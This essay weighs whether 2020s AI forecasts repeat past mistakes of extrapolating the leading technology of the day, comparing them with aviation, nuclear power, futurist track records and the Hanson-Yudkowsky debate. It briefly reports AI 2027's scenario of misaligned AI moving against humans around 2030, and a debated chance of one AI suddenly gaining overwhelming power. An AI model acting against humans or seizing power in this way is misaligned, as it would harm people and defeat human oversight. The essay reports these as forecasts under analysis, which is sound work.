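# Do AI forecasts of the 2020s repeat the mistake of extrapolating the technology of the day?

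## What is the era-technology extrapolation error, and who is accused of it now?

The era-technology extrapolation error is the mistake of forecasting the long-run future by projecting the most prominent, fastest-moving technology of the forecaster's own time. The term is not standard, but the mistake is familiar. The first pattern of error identified in *What we got wrong*, an EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) review of failed predictions, is that forecasters stand too close to the present, overrate its trends and extend them forward.

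In 1900 the American engineer John Elfreth Watkins expected electric ships to cross from New York to Liverpool in two days, and electric wires under the soil to keep gardens growing through the winter. By the 1950s and 1960s forecasters were more excited about speed, space and the atom. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected in 1954 that electricity would become too cheap to meter, and *Time* magazine in 1966, as EUISS recounts, predicted that people would travel by ballistic missile at the turn of the millennium. In 1997 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, predicted that children who grew up with the internet would not know what nationalism was.

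Artificial intelligence is the fastest-moving technology of the 2020s, and critics now say that people who expect it to transform the world within years are making the same mistake. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that influential forecasts extend benchmark charts that greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research work.

The charge depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the likely outcome of a new one. If AI is compared with electricity, jet travel and the internet, it is reasonable to expect a large effect that arrives late and in an unexpected form. Defenders of the forecasts reply that those technologies gave human inventors new things to work on, whereas AI could itself invent things, including better AI. If it can, they say, technologies that had to wait for human researchers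 are the wrong comparison.

### Three claims inside the charge

Critics tend to make three claims together in this accusation, though each could be true without the others. One is that the trend will flatten. Technologies commonly follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, then slows and levels off near a limit. The early part of the curve looks like endless growth, which misled forecasters who expected travel to keep getting faster. Today's airliners cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Whether AI progress will flatten is a question about engineering and its inputs, which technical measurements can in principle settle.

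A separate claim is that AI's capabilities will not translate into impact. Concorde flew as fast as its designers intended but, as EUISS notes, never made the necessary profit. Technology can advance as predicted while daily life changes little, because customers do not want the product or because firms, regulators and habits take decades to change. Testing this claim requires economic statistics rather than benchmarks, and the evidence will come slowly.

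Critics also say that the forecast neglects other forces that will matter more. EUISS gives the example of women's entry into paid work, which it says no futurist anticipated. This criticism is the hardest to test in advance, because nobody has identified the neglected force. It is also the weakest against AI forecasts in particular, because even if something else matters more in 2050, AI may still have changed the world as much as steam did.

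A forecast that AI will match human experts by a certain year depends only on the trend continuing, while a forecast of economic upheaval also depends on AI having the predicted impact. It is also risky to assume that a forecast makes the extrapolation error, since forecasters can underestimate technology too. EUISS lists technologies that arrived sooner than forecasters expected, including mobile phones and television. It also claims that translation will always require a human translator, which looks much more doubtful now than when the review appeared.

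### What the accused forecasts claim

Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best known of the forecasts, is written as a story. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The scenario runs from clumsy AI agents in 2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027, then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors writes that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend,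 could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027, the year in the title, was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely. Critics who treat every detail as a firm prediction therefore overstate what the group claimed. But the group also gave predictive accuracy as its goal, so it cannot dismiss criticism on the grounds that the scenario is fiction.

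Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case most directly from trend lines a year earlier, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main quantity was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was roughly tripling each year and that better algorithms were worth about another tripling, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Adding the improvements from turning chatbots into agents, he found AGI by 2027 plausible. After that, he argued, vast numbers of automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

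His forecast seems to have changed little since. According to Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian news report on a leaked letter to investors, Aschenbrenner now expects AGI between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, unless a serious technical obstacle or regulation slows progress. He also reportedly expects automation to eliminate 15–20% of office jobs in advanced economies between 2028 and 2030.

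The heads of the leading AI companies have made similar forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He considered limits on AI's impact, giving slow experiments, laws and human institutions as reasons why progress would not be faster still. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets his "powerful AI" as a system that could fully or almost fully automate AI research and much of the other scientific work that people can do remotely. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

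Both men sell the technology they describe, which is a reason to discount what they say about it. It may not be a reason to discount it by much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found company leaders only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest behind. (Todd had himself argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral scorer.)

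All these forecasts rest on the idea that automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* calls the "AI 2027 worldview". Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two for that reason. "Extrapolation" therefore describes only half of the argument. The forecasters project present trends up to the point where AI can do AI research, then rely on a theory of feedback that predicts faster progress than those trends. Examples of past trends that did not continue cast doubt on the projection but do not by themselves refute the theory.

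### The transformative-AI view and the normal-technology view

The transformative-AI view holds that AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within years or a few decades, mainly by automating research. Some who hold it expect explosive growth, with world output growing about ten times faster than in recent decades, often 30% a year or more. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Someone can hold this view without accepting the dates or catastrophes of *AI 2027*, for example by expecting AGI in 2045 and a happy outcome.

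The normal-technology view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of their paper, quotes their expectation that transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". On this view, laboratory research cannot get far ahead of real-world use, because inventors need lessons that only use provides. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have to be proven on roads and build on 20 years of development. Much of the dispute is about whether AI research is more like AlphaZero or Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that societies keep people in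 charge of AI systems, which would itself slow the change.

### How far apart the forecasts are

By late 2026, published forecasts differed by decades. Three sources are often cited. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly revises its forecasts, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, has pooled the guesses of more than 1,700 people.

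| Source | Date of forecast | What arrives | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
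| Metaculus | March 2026 | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | Median September 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes leading professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved the most. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both relied on the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR of how long a task, in skilled-human working time, a model can complete at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Kokotajlo thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, or growing roughly eightfold and sixfold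 a year respectively.

In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method that makes the assumptions behind such a forecast easy to see. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess of this multiplier over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, the date slips only to spring 2030. Misjudging the present speed-up therefore shifts the date by about two years, but a slowdown in its growth could delay it by decades, so the claim that progress will flatten matters most for this forecast.

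In November, the forecast dates moved earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration the size Lifland and colleagues now infer at under 4%. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The evidence is thinner than that shift suggests, because Anthropic redacted the most important data and OpenAI, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, even the blogger Zvi, who thinks the revisions point the right way, puts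 the odds of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even.

Lifland's median for AGI had earlier moved the other way, from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A sceptic may see a small version of the extrapolation error here, with each forecast following the latest few months of news. The forecasters can answer that they revised their dates in both directions as evidence came in, as forecasters should.

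The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI is easy to misread. Its definition of AGI, as given by Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, is demanding: AI that surpasses the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The date also assumes that AGI comes this century. The median panellist put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, not 50%. The panel answered months before METR's report. Lee contrasts the institute's careful wording with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose last prediction for the coming year reads "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will grade that prediction without a definition.

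Metaculus uses a list of tests. One is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, a test that Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. Another requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. A system could pass all the tests and still be unable to do most jobs. In August 2025, the median forecast was July 2032, and the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reported that the median had moved to February 2033 by early September 2026.

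The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by half a century. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked when all occupations could be automated, they gave 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close, and the survey team says it is unclear why the gap is so large. In the 2016 survey, the answer to the question about tasks was 2061.

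When the forecast dates arrive, judging the forecasts will depend as much on their conditions as on their definitions. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and its members are urging governments and companies to make sure that it does not. Amodei is also pushing for a slower pace. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that there is a second instalment of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with proposals for legislation. If such a slowdown happens, a 2027 without major AI advances will not count against these forecasts.

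## What is the case that AI forecasts repeat the error?

The case is easiest to see in aviation, where a long exponential trend stopped within a few years. In Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined a Boeing engineer in the mid-1960s guessing what air travel would be like fifty years later. In the 1920s, when the engineer was a boy, an airliner such as the Junkers G-24 flew at 170 km/h. The DC-3 of the 1930s reached 333 km/h, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s 480 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of the late 1950s nearly 1,000 km/h. Speed had doubled roughly every 13 years. At that rate, airliners would have reached about 20,000 km/h by 2014.

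The engineer had more evidence than a curve, because the next generation of aircraft already existed. The Valkyrie, an experimental bomber, could cruise at more than three times the speed of sound. Boeing had put its best engineers on a supersonic airliner, the 2707, and its second team on the 747, which it expected to be a stopgap and end up carrying freight. The supersonic Concorde flew passengers for 25 years. Yet the Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner at the time of the talk, flies slower than the 707.

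Cegłowski gives three reasons why aircraft stopped getting faster. Each increase in speed required more fuel and exotic materials than the last. Supersonic flight also caused sonic booms and damaged the ozone layer, side effects its designers had not taken seriously. And the existing aircraft were good enough, since very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours rather than six. He expected computing to follow the same pattern, and predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like the internet of 2014.

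The trend in aviation stopped even though a working successor technology was ready. This is also a counterexample to a common defence of long-run trends. Enthusiasts often concede that any one technology follows an S-curve, but say that a new one will take over when the old one levels off. The software engineer Dan Luu finds this reasoning in the 2005 book by Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting a "singularity" of runaway progress.

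The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) calls the underlying habit "exponentialism". He says an exponential can fail because it reaches a physical limit, because customers stop wanting more, or because it was never exponential. His example of the second is the iPod. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2003, and storage at that price doubled every year to 160 gigabytes in 2007. Another decade of doubling would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPod in 2017 had 128, because people stopped needing more once their whole music collection fitted.

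Brooks thought AI was a case of the third failure. He argued that deep learning had taken thirty years to succeed and that there was no law for predicting how often such breakthroughs would come. His argument looked more reasonable in 2017 than it does now, since AI has improved fairly steadily as developers have added training compute. His other two kinds of failure remain possible, and finding out whether AI trends are already flattening requires measuring them.

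Atomic power offers another parallel, though a limited one. Sam Altman has applied Lewis Strauss's phrase about electricity, "too cheap to meter", to intelligence. Reactors get a great deal of energy from a little fuel, but customers still had to pay for building the plants and carrying the power to their homes. Similarly, a single answer from an AI model is cheap, but it depends on an expensive data centre.

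If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by anywhere near two-thirds a year, as Aschenbrenner's estimate implies, that ability will keep getting cheaper in a way that nuclear reactors never did.

### AI's own failed forecasts

AI researchers have been badly wrong about AI before. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the field's old predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

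The mathematician I. J. Good is the most relevant precedent because he made the argument that today's forecasters make. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler made a looser version of the same argument about technology in general, which he said "feeds on itself". One of his examples was the speed of travel, though airliners had already stopped getting faster.

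The reply that AI is different because it feeds back into invention is more than sixty years old, and forecasters have used it to predict changes by several dates, which passed without them. These failures are a good reason to distrust the dates but weaker evidence against the feedback, because no machine of the 1970s or 1990s was good enough to start it.

The record of early AI forecasts is also less embarrassing than its reputation. In his most quoted line, from 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article, which misnamed Alan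 Turing as "Ronald", was unreliable.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field believed. Of these, 27% expected adult-human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Most were too optimistic, since it had not arrived by 2022, but most did not expect it within the decade. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders, and few experts then spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

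These early forecasters also had no trend to extrapolate. Many believed that chess captured the essence of thought, so a machine that mastered it would be close to mastering everything. Their failure shows that experts can misjudge how hard intelligence is to build, but it is weaker evidence about how well people forecast when they extend a measured trend.

### How past futurists have scored

Luu graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which he used to avoid choosing the people himself. He found that 4 of 59 predictions by Kurzweil were correct, or 7%, using the same list of predictions from which Kurzweil's admirers claim 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%.

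Luu blames several habits, including having superficial knowledge, treating one technology as the cure for everything, and failing to study past mistakes. The habit most relevant to AI is projecting a curve without learning what produces it. Kurzweil wrote around 2000 that computer performance was growing faster than exponentially. Semiconductor engineers already expected this growth to run into trouble, and undergraduate courses were teaching why. In 2001 Kurzweil also predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He started from a gain of almost half a year annually, but the actual American figure was 0.2 years.

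The internet era also has an example of failure to learn from mistakes. In 1997 *Wired* magazine forecast 25 years of prosperity, with people on Mars by 2020. Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* describes how Peter Leyden, who co-wrote the forecast, later declared that its broad story had come true and went on to write optimistically about generative AI.

Luu found that people with detailed technical knowledge predicted more accurately, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu picked these people from memory, which he admits may bias the comparison. If he is right that technical knowledge helps, today's AI forecasters have an advantage, since many of them have built or tested the systems they write about. But Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that specific expertise made no difference to the accuracy of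 American predictions.

Luu thinks modern methods still have this problem. He criticises an Open Philanthropy model of when transformative AI will arrive, because its answer depends heavily on one guess about how much cheaper computing will become. Depending on that guess, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%. In his view, a long report and careful probabilities cannot make up for a key guess made without deep knowledge of chips.

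Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists much more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions, nearly all of which were about events at least 30 years away. Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

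Asimov's correct predictions were often impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also predicted, during the space race, that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though he wrongly expected cars to hover. Heinlein made many outlandish predictions about space travel, and was right on only 1 of the 17 predictions that Arb rated difficult. Both men lived through the same excitement about rockets, so the extrapolation error is evidently avoidable.

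A third test uses the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. By their ratings, about 45% were accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90–95% to come true, so their overconfidence was a worse failing than their hit rate.

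Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that accuracy varied widely and was highest in computers and communication. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasting. The four worst included two about human hibernation and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and power.

| Forecaster | Scored by | Right, leaving out near misses | Right, counting near misses as wrong |
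|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Luu | – | 7% |
| Kaku | Luu | – | 3% |
| Dixon | Luu | – | 10% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | 32% | 28% |
| Kahn and Wiener | Albright's panel | – | About 45% |

### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up, partly because Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses. That omission explains little of the gap between the three novelists and Luu's futurists. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, and even if all of them count as wrong, the novelists score between 28% and 40%, several times better than the futurists.

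The difference in what they counted as a prediction matters more. Arb accepted many vague statements and reported that almost none of them named a year and a measurable result. Luu would have refused to grade some of the predictions that Arb marked correct, such as one that something "may well" happen. The people Luu graded had often named a product and a date, which gives a prediction more ways to fail.

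Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and they judge the same evidence differently. Volunteers had rated his 1999 predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, and he calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 came out as true. Karnofsky gives partial credit for a prediction that was roughly right, while Luu counts it as a failure.

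They also want the answer for different purposes. Karnofsky was defending the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he needed only to show that long-range forecasts are right often enough to deserve attention. A hit rate of a third or a half is enough for that. Luu wants to know which methods to trust. Both can be right, because a record like Asimov's would justify preparing for transformative AI but not confidence that it will arrive in a particular year. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good score, so 45% on one set of predictions is weak evidence about the odds of a much bolder forecast.

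### How common is the error?

To show that extrapolating the leading technology is a systematic error, a critic would need to know how often such forecasts fail and how often other forecasts fail. None of these scorings provides those rates, because none separates the two kinds of forecast. Luu and Arb sorted predictions by author, and Albright sorted them by field.

Wise found that fewer than half of the predictions he examined had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, so a critic who responds to AI forecasts by assuming continuity is not obviously more likely to be right. However, predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which supports critics who doubt forecasts of AI's impact.

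Memorable failures probably also make past forecasts look less accurate than they were. People still laugh at predictions of atomic-powered everything, while a correct prediction about reading on a phone now sounds ordinary. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, says he often smirked at an old claim and then realised that it had come true under a different name. Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but he notes that people underestimated computers and wireless telephony.

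The critics have underestimated technology too. In 2014 Cegłowski mocked fears of AI by saying that the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models now write and debug programs much longer than a page. Both men expected the slow progress of their own time to continue, which is close to the mistake they were criticising.

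Computing is the hardest case for the critics to explain. Nuclear power, rockets and computers were all advancing quickly in the 1960s, and extrapolating from the first two looks like an obvious mistake only in hindsight. In 1965, Gordon Moore used four data points to project that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years. The trend lasted about fifty, though the doubling slowed. Since AI runs on computers, defenders of AI forecasts can reasonably group them with the extrapolation that worked.

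The record of computing gives some support to forecasts that AI models will keep improving, but much less to forecasts of what the economy will look like when they do. Kurzweil and Kaku, both computing enthusiasts, went wrong mostly by assuming that better computers would quickly transform everything else. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

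### Would AI stop for the reasons aircraft did?

Physics allowed very fast aircraft, and the SR-71 spy plane flew at three times the speed of sound for decades. But drag and heat made speed expensive, and the expense was what mattered to airlines. AI depends on chips and electricity, which also have physical limits, but computing can get around some of them by dividing work among processors. Air travel has no equivalent, because adding planes doesn't shorten a passenger's trip. Around 2005 Intel gave up on a 7 GHz processor because it ran too hot, and began putting several slower processors on each chip. Cegłowski saw this as the end of the exponential era. But modern AI runs on chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, so the change he regarded as a retreat turned out to suit it well.

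Cost is the closest parallel between AI and supersonic flight. If developers keep tripling training compute each year and chips do not get cheaper as quickly, each generation of models will cost more than the last. At some point the extra revenue from a better model may not cover the cost of training it, just as the extra revenue from supersonic seats did not cover their cost to airlines. Better algorithms could postpone that point, while limits on the supply of compute, power, data and money may bring it forward, possibly to around 2030.

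Limited demand is only partly a constraint on AI. Someone who wants an email rewritten gains little from a model that can do research mathematics, so the market for simple uses could become saturated, as the iPod's did. It is harder to see what would be "good enough" for a drug company looking for new medicines, or for an AI company using its own models to develop better ones. AI may help its developers build the next model, whereas faster airliners did not help Boeing's engineers design the next airliner. If so, AI developers will want better models even after ordinary customers are satisfied.

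Regulation could stop AI progress more abruptly than any of these. Cegłowski doesn't mention it in his talk, but in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, closing many routes Concorde might have flown. AI has side effects that could provoke a similar response, and some of the people building it already want to slow down. However, the ban did not apply to the military, and air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft because they wanted speed for reasons that had little to do with ticket prices. Governments that see AI as a source of military power may likewise keep developing it, even if they restrict what the public can use.

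## Which past events should AI be compared with?

Supersonic aircraft are only one possible comparison for AI. A forecaster who compares it instead with electricity, the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of the human brain will expect something quite different.

Forecasters take the outside view when they use a reference class, and the inside view when they work from the details of the case. A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of estimating how long a team will need to design a curriculum. A forecaster taking the inside view would study the curriculum and its designers, while one taking the outside view would find out how long past teams took.

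The outside view works well for problems like this. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. Anyone who based a forecast on that answer instead of the students' plans would have been right.

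Nobody has a record like that for AI. Forecasters have proposed at least five looser comparisons, and each suggests a different size and speed for AI's effects.

### Five comparisons

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because almost every industry can use them but has to reorganise its work to get the full benefit. AI seems to fit that description. If it does, its effects will be large but slow, as electricity's were when factories switched from steam to electric motors. Economic growth will stay within its usual range, since neither electricity nor the internet made it explosive. The weakness of the comparison is that neither technology could do an engineer's job.

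Earlier AI booms are the most obvious comparison, since they involved the same field and many of the same promises. They suggest that AI will disappoint, with useful products in a few niches and little effect on the wider economy. But there have been only two or three such booms, and they all ended long before a machine could write a useful program from a request in plain English. A blogger who posts as "taw" used a much wider class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put their success rate at 0%. That figure depends on which beliefs are counted, since people who expected factories and railways to create a new world were right.

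AI companies use their own models to build better models, so AI could also be compared with tools that sped up research. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses the work of the American computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help his team make better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

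The economist Robin Hanson thinks this was because most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like Engelbart's tools, it will make research faster, but the gains will build up gradually across the industry. Yudkowsky answers that the feedback in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak. A mouse may help an engineer work faster, but the engineer still has to do the inventing.

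Hanson prefers to compare AI with the beginnings of farming and industry, each of which made the whole economy grow much faster. He estimated from the statistics of these and earlier transitions that the next one would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Even explosive growth would be far slower than that, so the outside view does not always give cautious forecasts.

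Yudkowsky thinks farming was too small a change to compare with self-improving AI. He compares it with only two past events, the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. He argues that before life began, no process in the universe could build on its own successes. A star that burned for longer, for example, did not pass on its qualities to other stars. The first molecule to copy itself changed that, and nobody could have predicted it from the trends of the previous nine billion years. Human intelligence was a similar change, because people could design things far faster than evolution could. If AI is comparable to these two events, past growth rates are no guide to what it will do, but two events are too few to predict when it will arrive.

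### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and he understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

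Hanson traced this gap to their methods. He used concepts that economists had already used to explain growth in many settings, while Yudkowsky used concepts of his own that few others had adopted or tested. Hanson also doubted a sudden takeover on historical grounds. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, which would make it difficult for one AI project to get far ahead.

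Yudkowsky replied that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand each part precisely. To predict when a student will finish an essay, it works better to look at past cases than at a detailed plan. But when the underlying causes change, he argued, this "outside view" fails too, because people disagree about which cases are similar. The best anyone can do then is think through the causes and draw loose conclusions, such as that progress will speed up, without saying by how much.

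Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The human engineers who produced that trend all thought at about the same speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, Yudkowsky argued, it would be strange to expect the doubling time to stay the same. The trend might instead speed up and then stop at a physical limit.

This is a good argument against extending old growth rates past the point where AI takes over research, but a much weaker argument for a sudden takeover by one AI, because "faster" could mean twice as fast or a million times as fast. Hanson was also unsure that his own trend would continue. When Yudkowsky asked him about it, he put the chance that it would not at between a quarter and a half.

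Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. They agreed that two approaches were feasible, writing an intelligent program by hand and copying a human brain in software, and Hanson expected the brain copies to come first. Today's leading systems are instead neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. Hanson could not have predicted this from economic history, and thinking about the causes did not lead Yudkowsky to predict it either.

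### The reference class problem

By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One person compares AI to failed prophecies, another compares it to farming, and Yudkowsky could reply by comparing it to the origin of life. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their comparison was right. Yudkowsky suspected that people first decide what they believe about AI and then look for a comparison that supports it.

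Hanson thought this was unfair. He had answered Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had not used the outside view to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a range, and thought concepts should be judged by how well they had worked before. He asked Yudkowsky to look at the track record of others who had used concepts such as "self-improving" to make predictions.

Statisticians and philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the reference class problem. Any single event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities, and the data don't determine which class to use. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer can check its classes against thousands of drivers,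 but nobody can do that for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

In 2005, Yudkowsky proposed a stricter standard in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He said a forecaster has an outside view only if they can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. Anything looser is an analogy. None of the five comparisons with AI meets that standard.

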